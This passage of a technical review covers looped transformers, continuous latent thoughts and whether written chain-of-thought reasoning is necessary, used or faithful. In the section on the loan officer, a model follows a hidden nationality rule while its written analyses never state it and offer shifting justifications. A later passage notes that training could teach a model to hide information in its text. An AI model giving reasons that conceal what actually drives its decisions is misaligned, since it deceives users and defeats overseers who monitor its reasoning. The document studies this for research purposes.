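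Only the earlier part of the path distinguishes these cases, so researchers need to combine it with the accuracy at each number of passes. Repeated stages don't show whether extra passes add anything either. The loop on the left performs the same operation every time, but it makes progress because each pass starts from a better number.

When a loop's state settles, running extra passes is less likely to make its predictions worse. Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed in how much of the old state they carried into the next pass. A model that kept a quarter of it predicted text equally well far beyond the 16 passes used in training, while one that kept all of it got worse. They leave open whether a settled state helps or restricts reasoning.

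### Whether the gate stops when the work is done

Some looped language models have a halting gate, the counterpart of HRM's halting signal. It is a component with its own designed function, and it can fail even if the loop works. After pass $t$, the gate gives a probability $e_t$ of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at pass $t$ is

$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - e_j),$$

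and the last pass receives whatever probability is left. With $e_1 = 0.2$ and $e_2 = 0.5$, for example, $q_1$ is 0.2 and $q_2$ is 0.4. The model stops when the running total of $q_t$ reaches a chosen threshold.

The same numbers also affect training. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that the usual objective is

$$\sum_{t} q_t\,\ell_t + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi),$$

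where $\ell_t$ is the loss after pass $t$, $\pi$ is a preferred distribution of stopping points, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training enforces it. A gate that expects to stop late therefore gives the early passes little training. If the model then wastes passes, either the gate's choice or the states it chooses from could be at fault.

To separate the two, Popescu and colleagues trained small models on modular arithmetic with up to six passes. Some had a gate, and others had fixed weights on the passes that favored the early ones. In the models with fixed weights, a simple rule ended the loop when the top answer was far enough ahead of the second. These models reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 passes and 99% with fewer than 1.6. Comparable models with gates needed 2.8 or 3.6 passes for 95%, depending on the type of gate, and never reached 98%.

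The gates did allow more passes for harder problems, but the damage had come from training with them. When the researchers ignored the gate and forced one of these models to run all six passes, it got only 76.1% right, compared with 100% for a model with fixed weights. When they froze the finished models and trained new gates on them, the new gates worked well on the model with fixed weights but did not help the one that had trained with a gate.

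Ouro's gate did better. Popescu and colleagues compared it with simple stopping rules on six tests for each of two model sizes. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in 5 of the 12 comparisons, used fewer passes in 7, and did both in 3. Many of the differences were small, so the gate is competitive, but there is little sign that it has learned more about when to stop than these rules capture.

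The gate also seems to stop late. Wang and Reid found that it put an average of 49% of its probability on stopping at the fourth pass, although that pass changed the top token only 8% of the time. The fourth pass may still improve the probabilities of other tokens. Stopping early doesn't always save computation, either. Le and colleagues cite a study of Ouro's released program in which the gate chose which pass's prediction to return, but the program still ran all the remaining passes.

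In the opposite failure, the loop works well but the gate works poorly. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, made the middle 12 layers of a small Qwen model repeatable and trained the model to follow chains such as "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve." Each pass should move one step along the chain. The model kept moving one step per pass even after Shapiro switched from grading every step to grading only the final answer.

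Shapiro set the number of passes by hand in these experiments, which tested the block without relying on a gate. The model got 84% right overall, and its accuracy stayed at 70% or more up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the length it had trained on step by step. A learned gate added to the working loop then failed to choose the right number of passes. The model's state doesn't settle when it reaches the right name, so an extra pass moves it on to the next name and gives a wrong answer. A test of the complete system could have led an engineer to blame the loop for the gate's mistakes.

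### Extra passes on multi-step problems

Shapiro taught the model its steps, but Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that looped models can also learn to combine facts when trained only on final answers. To work out who is married to the performer of "Imagine", an ordinary transformer must find John Lennon in its early layers and Yoko Ono in its later ones. If it stored the fact about Lennon's wife only in its early layers, it can't use that fact for the second step. A looped model can use it because it runs the same layers again.

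In one experiment, small models trained on 40,000 invented facts and many two-step combinations of them, but 5% of the facts were left out of every combination. An ordinary four-layer model never learned to combine these held-out facts. A model that ran the same four layers twice did learn to combine them, while an ordinary model with eight separate layers failed however long it trained. Both of these models applied eight layers in total, so the benefit came from reusing the layers and not from extra computation.

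Kohli and colleagues found that extra passes helped on longer chains, an effect that the sweeps on Huginn had mostly failed to show. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 steps. It struggled with longer chains when run with eight passes, but with more passes it solved chains of up to 24 steps. Adding still more passes eventually made the answers worse, and models trained with four passes or fewer gained nothing from extra ones. A rule that stopped the loop when its output hardly changed often stopped too early, while the model could still be unsure of the answer, so Kohli and colleagues also required the model to be confident before stopping.

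Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, used counterfactual replacement to check what such loops carry from step to step. In one kind of small looped model, trained on chains of up to 11 steps, they replaced the state for an intermediate name with a state from a chain with a different starting point. On 14-step chains, this changed the final answer to the one implied by the inserted name in 73% of cases. The loop therefore used the content of its intermediate results, even on chains longer than those in training.

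A result can remain readable after the model can no longer use it. When Liang and colleagues inserted a newly computed name at a later point in the chain, the score for the correct next step was 0.65. After extra passes, they could still read the name correctly 97% of the time, but the score fell to 0.04. Adding a single direction to the old state brought the score back up to 0.70.

Performance also breaks down on much longer chains. In the same kind of model, the average peak probability of the correct intermediate name fell from 0.98 at step 5 to 0.71 at step 16 of a 29-step chain. The loops rarely recovered from a mistake, so even a low error rate per step makes a long chain likely to fail. If each step had a 3% chance of going wrong and no error were corrected, a 20-step chain would be correct only 54% of the time.

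Some correct answers to long problems did not come from the intended steps. In one task, the model repeatedly multiplied a number by a new value, added 1, and kept the remainder after division by 50. Liang and colleagues found that models could solve long versions even though many of the earlier intermediate values were hard to read from their states. The arithmetic allows the model to discard some information along the way. If a later multiplier is 10, for example, only the previous number's remainder after division by 5 affects the answer. On such problems, solving longer chains with more passes is not evidence that each pass carries out one step.

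## Continuous thoughts: Coconut, CODI and visual latents

A model with continuous thoughts uses its last hidden state at one position as the input at the next, whereas a looped model repeats its layers. These vectors are meant to replace written reasoning, so they leave no text for a person to check. Whether a trained model uses them to reason depends on the task and on how the model learned to produce them.

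### How vectors replace written steps

When a language model reasons in writing, it converts its last hidden state $h_t$ into a single token $x_{t+1}$. It then looks up that token's input vector, $E(x_{t+1})$, and processes it at the next position. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which skips the token. If $e_{t+1}$ is the input at the next position, then

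$$e_{t+1} = E(x_{t+1}) \ \text{ for a written step}, \qquad e_{t+1} = h_t \ \text{ for a continuous thought}.$$

Choosing a token throws away whatever else the hidden state contained, such as other plausible next steps. Coconut keeps it.

Nobody knows in advance what the vectors should contain, so Coconut learns them from worked solutions in stages. At first the model writes out every step. At stage $k$, continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ steps, and the loss covers only the remaining text. A vector therefore lowers the loss only if it helps the model predict later steps or the answer. By the last stage, the model generates a fixed number of continuous thoughts, usually six, and then writes only the answer.

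Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with two tasks that one model learns together. In the teacher task, the model learns to write out the solution and the answer. In the student task, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\big|h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}}\big|,$$

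where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed weights and $M$ is the number of layers. The last term compares the two tasks' hidden states at the token just before the answer, and it pushes the student to arrive there in the same state as if it had read the written steps. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small network before feeding it back.

With GPT-2, both methods solved more school maths problems than a model trained to answer directly. Coconut solved 34.1%, compared with 16.5% for the direct model and 42.9% for one that wrote out its steps. In the CODI experiments, CODI solved 43.7%, the direct model 19.1% and the model that wrote out its steps 44.1%.

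### Signs of search and of stored sums

Hao and colleagues also created ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Each puzzle lists statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model must say which of two categories someone called Alex belongs to. The statements form a network with many dead ends. Coconut answered 97.0% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 77.5% for the model that wrote out its steps.

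To find out what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues stopped them early, made the model write the next step in words, and recorded the probability it gave each category. In one puzzle, the most likely category after one thought was "lempus", with a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which Alex can reach through "grimpus" but not through "lempus". They interpreted this as breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several paths open and gradually drops the wrong ones.

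The evidence for CODI came from the logit lens. Shen and colleagues applied the output layer to each thought and often found the calculation's intermediate results among the top five tokens. Among problems that CODI answered correctly, these results matched the reference solution 97.1% of the time with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. When they trained GPT-2 to write out only such intermediate results, it solved 34.0% of the problems, almost ten percentage points below CODI. So even if CODI uses the readable numbers, they don't account for all of its accuracy.

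None of this involved changing a thought and checking whether the answer changed. Hao and colleagues did run ablations in which they retrained the model, and these already gave reason for caution. One control used pause tokens, which are learned placeholders that are the same for every problem. Like continuous thoughts, they give the model extra positions at which to compute, but they don't feed the last layer's output back into the first layer.

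| Version of GPT-2 | ProsQA | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Pause tokens, same stages | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| No extra positions, same stages | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Continuous thoughts, no stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |
| Trained only on answers | 76.7% | 16.5% |

On the puzzles, nearly all of the improvement came from the staged training, and a model could get that improvement without any thoughts. On maths, feeding the hidden state back raised the score by ten points more than pause tokens did. The thoughts therefore added least on the puzzles, which is also where the evidence for search came from.

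### Swapping thoughts between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers depend on the content of their reasoning. They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason either in writing or with five continuous thoughts. They then gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different question. On Llama 3 8B, swapping written reasoning cut accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping continuous thoughts left it at about 61%. In the other three models, swapping continuous thoughts changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points.

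The thoughts did have some effect. Swapping them changed Llama 3's answer to 17.9% of the questions, so the swap must have corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Across the four models, swapping the thoughts changed 8% to 23% of answers, while swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75%.

These results may not apply far beyond this experiment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ProntoQA, another set of logic puzzles about invented categories, but made the swaps on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test knowledge. A model could rely on its thoughts to follow a chain of categories but not need them to answer a history question. The comparison with text is also uneven, because written reasoning from another question may state that question's answer outright, and the model can copy it.

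In a second experiment, they altered hidden states so that a probe no longer detected a harmful request, and checked whether the model's response changed as intended. On Llama 3, this worked in 50% of cases when they altered the written reasoning and in 5% when they altered the thoughts. On Qwen 2.5, the rates were 11.9% and 9.6%. Written reasoning normally takes up many more than five positions, which gives this kind of intervention more chances to work.

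### The same patterns without feedback

Aswal and colleagues avoided the mismatch between training and test by giving each model one task, either ProsQA or school maths. They trained small GPT-2 models as Coconut, CODI and two controls. One control used pause tokens and followed Coconut's training stages. The other was a Coconut model whose training drew examples from a different stage 30% of the time.

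The pattern that had suggested search also appeared in the pause-token model. As the number of pause tokens grew, the probability of the right categories rose and the model became less uncertain, even though it never fed a thought back. The Coconut model with mixed stages fed its thoughts back but showed the reverse pattern, with the probability of the right categories falling at the second step. It still solved 96.0% of the puzzles. The pattern therefore doesn't require feedback, and a model can solve the puzzles without showing it.

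The measurement may explain this. At stage $k$ of Coconut's training, the model has to write step $k+1$ after $k$ thoughts, and the search test uses the same task. Any model trained through these stages should therefore do well on the test, whatever it does when it answers directly.

The evidence that the thoughts store intermediate results had the same problem. These results were readable more often in the pause-token model than in CODI, though the pause-token model solved only 26.4% of the maths problems and CODI solved 41.8%. If the thoughts worked like an ordered scratchpad, the first thought should hold the first result, the second thought the second result, and so on. In every model, the match between thoughts and results became much worse for later steps.

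The readable numbers may still come from the model's calculation, since a transformer can compute an intermediate result within its layers at any position, including a pause token. But the same numbers appear in models without feedback, so finding them in CODI is not evidence that CODI's special training put them there or that the answer depends on them.

### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then deleted the thoughts from the finished models.

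| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | School maths | School maths, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the puzzles, Coconut does not need its continuous thoughts, but on maths it loses more than three-quarters of its accuracy without them. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, describe a similar split in a separate study by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, where removing or shortening the thoughts hardly affected performance on logic problems, but the thoughts mattered more in maths.

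The 28-point loss on maths overstates what the thoughts contribute. Coconut without its thoughts did worse than a model trained only on answers, probably because it had been trained with those positions present. The retrained ablation by Hao and colleagues gives a better estimate of what the design adds. In that test, a model that went through the same training stages without thoughts scored 12.5 points below Coconut.

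Removing the continuous thoughts from the model trained with mixed stages raised its score by 8.3 points to 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model trained to reason in words. The removal may have switched the model to another method, writing out its steps, because its training kept returning to early stages in which it did this.

### Restoring the thoughts and changing their strength

Tracing avoids this difficulty because the thoughts stay in place. Aswal and colleagues used a problem with a different answer as the corrupted input, restored selected hidden states, and measured the recovery by the indirect effect.

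On the puzzles, restoring the thoughts recovered essentially nothing in any model, while restoring the states at the problem's words recovered a lot. On maths, restoring a single thought helped a little. Restoring all six worked better than restoring any other part of the input in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. The thoughts could shift the model towards the original answer even though the rest of its input described a different problem.

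This includes the model with mixed stages, which did better on maths without its thoughts. Those thoughts strongly influenced its answers, but an engineer who saw only that deleting them raised the score might have concluded that they had no effect.

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions within each thought that matter most. For every thought position, they computed how the loss would respond to small changes in the vector across many problems, and kept the few directions that accounted for 95% of this response. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the intervention on a thought $h$ is

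$$h' = h + (a-1)\,BB^{\top}h.$$

Setting $a$ to 0 removes the part of the thought that lies along these directions, setting it to 1 leaves that part unchanged, and larger values amplify it. An equal number of random directions served as a control.

On maths, removing the chosen directions lowered accuracy in every model, while removing random ones had no effect. This is good evidence that the thoughts exert their influence mainly through a small part of each vector. On the puzzles, removing the chosen directions did not lower accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed some answers. In Coconut and the pause-token model, it changed significantly more answers than amplifying random directions did.

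They conclude that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, and that sorting thoughts into "used" and "bypassed" hides too much. The maths results fit this well. CODI kept about 60% of its accuracy without thoughts and Coconut about 20%, yet restoring the thoughts had a large effect in both. The puzzle results are weaker support because the experiment amplified the directions by up to 100 times, and a model may respond to a vector that large even if the ordinary one doesn't influence it.

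The way the thoughts change from step to step agrees with the other tests. On the puzzles, the best prediction of Coconut's next thought was a copy of the last one, so the vectors were hardly developing. On maths, they changed in a more complex but still predictable way. Aswal and colleagues report that *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studied Coconut and CODI on models of up to 4 billion parameters, found that influence was spread unevenly across the steps. Their own main experiments used one small model per task and six thoughts, so their exact measurements of how much the models used the thoughts may not carry over to larger systems.

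### Thoughts that researchers can steer

The most favourable account of continuous thoughts is *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* by Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), who trained versions of Coconut and CODI on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A simple linear map could convert the thoughts into close approximations of the hidden states at the end of written steps, and slightly changing an early thought could lead to a different answer.

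| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Turn an early thought towards one that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought in the direction that most favours the answer | 24.1% |
| Delete all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Replace all thoughts with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues see the thoughts as structured plans that a researcher can steer. They also used such edits to improve performance on maths tests. Accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 1.8 points in all 90 combinations of edit, model, training method and test. The gains are small, but their consistency shows that the models can respond to changes in their thoughts.

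The full replacement fits less well with the idea that the thoughts hold a plan for the current problem. A plan for another problem should have made the answer wrong, but it changed only one answer in forty. Deleting the thoughts did more damage than replacing them, which suggests that their presence mattered more than their content. Chang and colleagues interpret the replacement as a transfer of plans, because 48.3% of the shifts went towards the other problem's answer. However, small shifts in random directions would also go that way about half the time.

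The contrast between the targeted edits and the full replacement resembles the GPT-2 case, where swapping one optimised direction had a much larger effect than swapping the whole component. Both edits in the table are designed to produce a particular answer. They show that an early thought is a good place to control the model from, but not that the model's own thoughts normally control it.

### Chess moves without the content of the thoughts

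Kshirsagar (2026) asked in *The Weight of Silence* whether reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on its continuous thoughts. The study first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to explain a chess position in five written sections and then give a move. Coconut's staged training replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded legal moves, and rewarded better ones more. On 100 test positions, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%.

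Kshirsagar changed the contents of the four thought positions before and after reinforcement learning. The unaltered model scored 58% in this second round instead of 61%, because of small numerical differences between runs.

| Content of the four positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| The same average vector every time | 48% | 58% |
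| Random vectors of normal size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Exact zeros | 1% | 9% |

The average and random vectors contain no information about the board, yet they did no harm, so the collapse with zeros must come from zero being an unfamiliar value to the model. In a repeat with 1,000 positions on the final model, removing the thoughts caused a small but statistically clear drop in performance, while the average and random vectors still made no measurable difference.

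Kshirsagar concludes that training with thoughts mainly improves the model's weights, and that the model doesn't use the thoughts when it plays. The tests support the second claim for legal moves. However, the model still wrote three sections of explanation between the thoughts and the move, and it could have worked out which moves were legal there. It also chose the best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as picking a legal move at random would, so there is little sign of any planning that the thoughts could have supported.

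The first half is less certain. A version that reasoned entirely in writing reached 52% after its own reinforcement learning, nine points below the version with thoughts. That gap could be chance, because each version was trained only once and the test used 100 positions.

### Pictures that add nothing to the picture

Some models that answer questions about images use continuous thoughts as intermediate visual steps. To answer a question about a small sign in a photograph, such a model might first produce vectors that represent a close-up of the sign. During training, the model learns to make these vectors match reference vectors, which another network computes from a helper image, usually a crop of the original.

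Viveiros and colleagues tested four of these systems, LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. They replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated picture, or skipped them. On two benchmarks, every model stayed within 2 percentage points of its normal accuracy under at least one replacement. The models could therefore reach about the same accuracy without the information in their vectors.

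Some replacements did cause damage. On a third dataset, replacing the vectors with zeros lowered the score of one version of Monet from 76% to 41%. The same model scored 78% when the vectors were skipped, so this was another case of harm from an unfamiliar value.

The models might have ignored the vectors because the vectors were poor, so Viveiros and colleagues supplied reference vectors from the correct helper image. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points. They suspected the training data was the cause, since a crop only repeats what the model can already find in the full image. To test this, they retrained LanteRn on two tasks in which the helper image added new information. In one, they masked the relevant part of the original image. In the other, the model had to work out how one Tetris-like shape had been rotated and apply the same rotation to another shape. The helper image showed the rotation.

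| Vectors given to LanteRn | Ordinary pictures | Masked pictures | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| None: a model trained with pause tokens | 79% | 59% | 34% |

With ordinary pictures, a model trained with pause tokens did just as well, so depending on the helper images offered no advantage during training. In the other two tasks, the model learned to use the vectors' content. When it was given the wrong vectors, its score on the shapes was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

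The same experiment also showed that LanteRn had not learned to make useful vectors, although the answering part of the model had learned to use them. Accuracy fell from 86% to 33% when LanteRn had to produce its own vectors for the shapes. These vectors were nearly identical across problems, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and were no closer to the right reference vectors than expected by chance.

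### Vectors that matter only by being there

*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies maths models that learn from pictures of written solutions. An image encoder turns the picture of a solution into a short series of vectors, and the model learns to produce similar vectors from the question alone. In an earlier system of this kind, Render-of-Thought (RoT), the result of ablating the vectors depended almost entirely on what replaced them.

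Removing RoT's vectors lowered its accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01. Accuracy was 0.42 when they were replaced with vectors from another problem, and 0.43 when the same vectors were used for every problem. The model needed vectors in those positions, but they didn't have to be specific to the problem. It behaved like the invented model that ignored the content of its memory table. Wei and colleagues also couldn't recover any worked solution from the vectors.

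A second system, DLR, had the opposite problem. It builds its vectors from a fixed set of codes, and a decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from them, but the model worked out its answer from the question instead. Its accuracy was 0.53 with the codes and 0.51 without them. When the researchers kept the codes and removed the question from the answering step, accuracy fell to 0.01.

Wei and colleagues blame a bypass that both systems share. The answering step has access to the question during training, so it can learn to answer without using the content of the vectors. Their method, CALR, adds a separate reader that must produce both the answer and the written solution from the vectors alone. This resembles the memory networks whose designers removed the direct path from the controller to the output.

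CALR passed the test that RoT had failed. Swapping vectors between problems lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the answering step still received the right question. A decoder recovered 74% of the current problem's intermediate values from the vectors, compared with 7% of another problem's. In the main comparison, CALR solved 63.8% of the school maths problems, RoT solved 37.8%, and a model that wrote out its steps solved 81.2%.

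Dependence on content doesn't show that the vectors do the reasoning. A reader that never sees the question can answer only if the vectors determine the answer, but the model might work out the answer first and then put it in the vectors along with a matching solution. One comparison suggests that at least some of the reasoning happens from one vector to the next. CALR with its separate reader solved 51.2% of the problems when it produced all 32 vectors at once, and 62.1% when it produced them in four blocks, each building on the ones before. However, the block version had also trained for longer.

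## Written reasoning: whether the answer depends on the text

Many language models work through a problem in ordinary words before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and anyone can read it, unlike a continuous thought. Treating the text as a record of how the model reached its answer combines three separate claims. The model needs the text if it does worse without it. It uses the text if changing the text's content changes the answer. The text is a true account if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the answer. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

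### A loan officer that never states its rule

For *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to assess loan applications. Each application gave the person's age, sex, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The model wrote an analysis and then recommended approval or rejection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for following a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model learned the rule after about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

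The analyses never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of them, hardly more than the 42.8% before training, and mostly where the model was restating the application. The model's other reasons shifted to fit the decision, so the text was not a true account of it. One applicant, a 65-year-old administrator, spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When the application described him as Canadian, the analysis treated this as a minor concern. When the researchers changed only his nationality, the analysis warned of financial strain and a high risk of default, and the recommendation flipped.

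One of the researchers later made the trained model answer immediately, without writing an analysis. Its recommendations were much the same, with a small drop in accuracy, so the model didn't need the text either.

Another test indicates that the model mostly followed its written analysis rather than ignoring it. The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the analysis did not mention nationality. They kept each analysis, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model make the recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although the learned rule now required the opposite.

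| Claim | Test | Result for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the text | Skip the analysis | Nearly the same recommendations |
| The model uses the text | Keep the analysis, switch the nationality | About 85% of recommendations follow the analysis |
| The text is a true account | Look for the rule among the stated reasons | Nationality never appears as a reason |

This model resembles the invented one with a backup table, except that it relies mainly on the written text. Its recommendation usually follows the analysis when there is one, but it can also answer directly from the application without one.

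### Text that outlives its purpose

Vestigial reasoning is text that training once rewarded but that no longer helps the model reach its answer. It can survive because reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards everything in a successful attempt. Early in training, a sentence that states the rule may help the model apply it. If the model later learns to apply the rule without stating it, stating it earns no extra reward, and nothing pushes the model to adopt the habit or drop it.

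If this explanation is right, training should encourage whatever reasons tended to accompany correct answers at the start. The loan researchers found this pattern when they repeated the experiment with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model came to use the relevant attribute in its analysis more often if doing so had gone with correct answers before training, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. The changes were modest, and the analyses rarely reflected the rule, except when the rule was to approve people with a positive net income.

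Vestigial reasoning may appear mainly in unusual setups, such as tests on unfamiliar inputs or training that also penalises a model for what its reasoning admits. The loan experiment had neither feature, but its task was simple enough to need no reasoning, and other parts of the training could also have preserved the text. The training gave a small reward for using the required format, which included a place for the analysis, and penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show that an accidental link with reward preserved the text.

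A length penalty would probably remove text that the answer doesn't depend on, but people disagree about whether to use one. The penalty might teach a model to pack information into its words in ways a reader can't see, but longer text has more room for hidden information. The unused text may also have some value as a trace of what the model would have considered earlier in training.

### When the answer stops changing

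Researchers can find out how much of the text a model needs by interrupting it and forcing an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined this method with two others. They trained probes to predict the model's eventual answer from its hidden states partway through the text. They also gave the text so far to a second language model and asked which answer, if any, it pointed to. If the probe can predict the answer well before the second model can, the first model's hidden states already reveal an answer that it hasn't yet written down.

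On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the final answer was often predictable from the start. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident in one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the outside reader all started close to chance and improved together.

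Boppana and colleagues summarised this by measuring the difference in how quickly the probe and the reader gained accuracy, where zero means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227. GPT-OSS therefore shows a much weaker contrast between easy and hard questions, and its text still lagged behind its hidden states on the hard ones.

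Difficulty also depends on the model. In the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance even on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. Some reasoning on MMLU did change the answer. For example, on a question about the programming language Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that was right for version 2. At the 38th step, its reasoning switched to version 3, which the question was about, and the probe's prediction changed too.

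*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B was forced to answer after every sentence of its reasoning, its answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures vary widely between tasks.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Queries in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
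| Maths problems with numeric answers | 76.5% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% |

The model therefore needed little or none of its text to choose a tool, but on most maths problems its final answer differed from its first. The percentages leave out brief reversals because Datta and colleagues counted a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences. This removes noise but could also remove a real correction in the final sentence.

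The tokens after the last change to the answer may still be useful, because nobody can identify that change until the text is complete. Checking a correct calculation leaves the answer unchanged, but the same check might have caught a mistake on another problem. Still, a simple probe could often detect when the model could stop. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, using the probe saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

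Making a model answer early shows whether it needs the rest of its written reasoning, but not whether it would ignore that reasoning. The loan model could give its recommendation immediately, yet when an analysis supported the opposite recommendation, the model usually followed the analysis.

### Relevant words and extra positions

Reasoning text gives a model more positions at which to compute, which might help whatever the words say. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the effect of the words by replacing a model's reasoning with other text of the same length, then forcing an immediate answer. They tested five open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

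| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy compared with no text |
|---|---|
| The model's own full reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

These models needed relevant, ordered text, and extra positions alone helped them little. They also did worse when given another question's reasoning, which shows that they used what they read. As with the swapped reasoning on Llama 3, though, some models may have copied the other question's answer. Copying may also explain the gain from the model's own reasoning, because the last part often states a conclusion, which the forced answer may only repeat. Accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the text, which supports this explanation.

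Models can learn to benefit from tokens that aren't meaningful words. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 New York University experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots, called filler tokens, work like the pause tokens in the controls for continuous thoughts.

Filler tokens don't feed a result back to the first layer, so they help mainly with calculations that a model can split into parallel parts, and less with long sequences in which each step needs the previous result. The models also needed special training to use them. The experiment showed that meaningless text can help a model, but it didn't show that ordinary reasoning models use their text this way. Ballon and colleagues' results with random tokens suggest that those five models did not.

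### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, many of them commercial systems whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. They deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning, gave it the question and the remaining sentences, and checked whether the answer changed. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that restore the original answer when only one sentence is present. They combined the two as

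$$\mathrm{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}).$$

For most of the models, deleting a sentence of the written reasoning usually left the answer unchanged. In GPT-5.4, it changed 0.1% of judgements about whether a film review was positive and 8.8% of answers to school maths problems. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 14.8% and 4.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini was the main exception, at about 88% on both tasks. Basu and Chakraborty concluded that most frontier models produce "decorative" reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes the steps affect the answer.

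But a low score can also mean that the text repeats information. Suppose a model has to add 3 and 4 and double the result. It writes "3 + 4 = 7" and "7 × 2 = 14", then checks the result with "3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 2 = 8" and "6 + 8 = 14". Deleting any one of these four sentences still leaves a complete calculation of 14. The necessity score is therefore zero, even if the model would fail without any of the text.

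Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection with a calculation. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. They conclude that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes, which they consider implausible. But the inequality gives at most 1,000 routes, and the example above shows that two are enough to bring necessity down to zero, so the calculation doesn't rule out redundancy.

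The sufficiency test has a different weakness, because the model is still given the question. GPT-5.4 reached the same judgement 98.2% of the time when given a single sentence, but it was also given the whole review and could have judged the review again.

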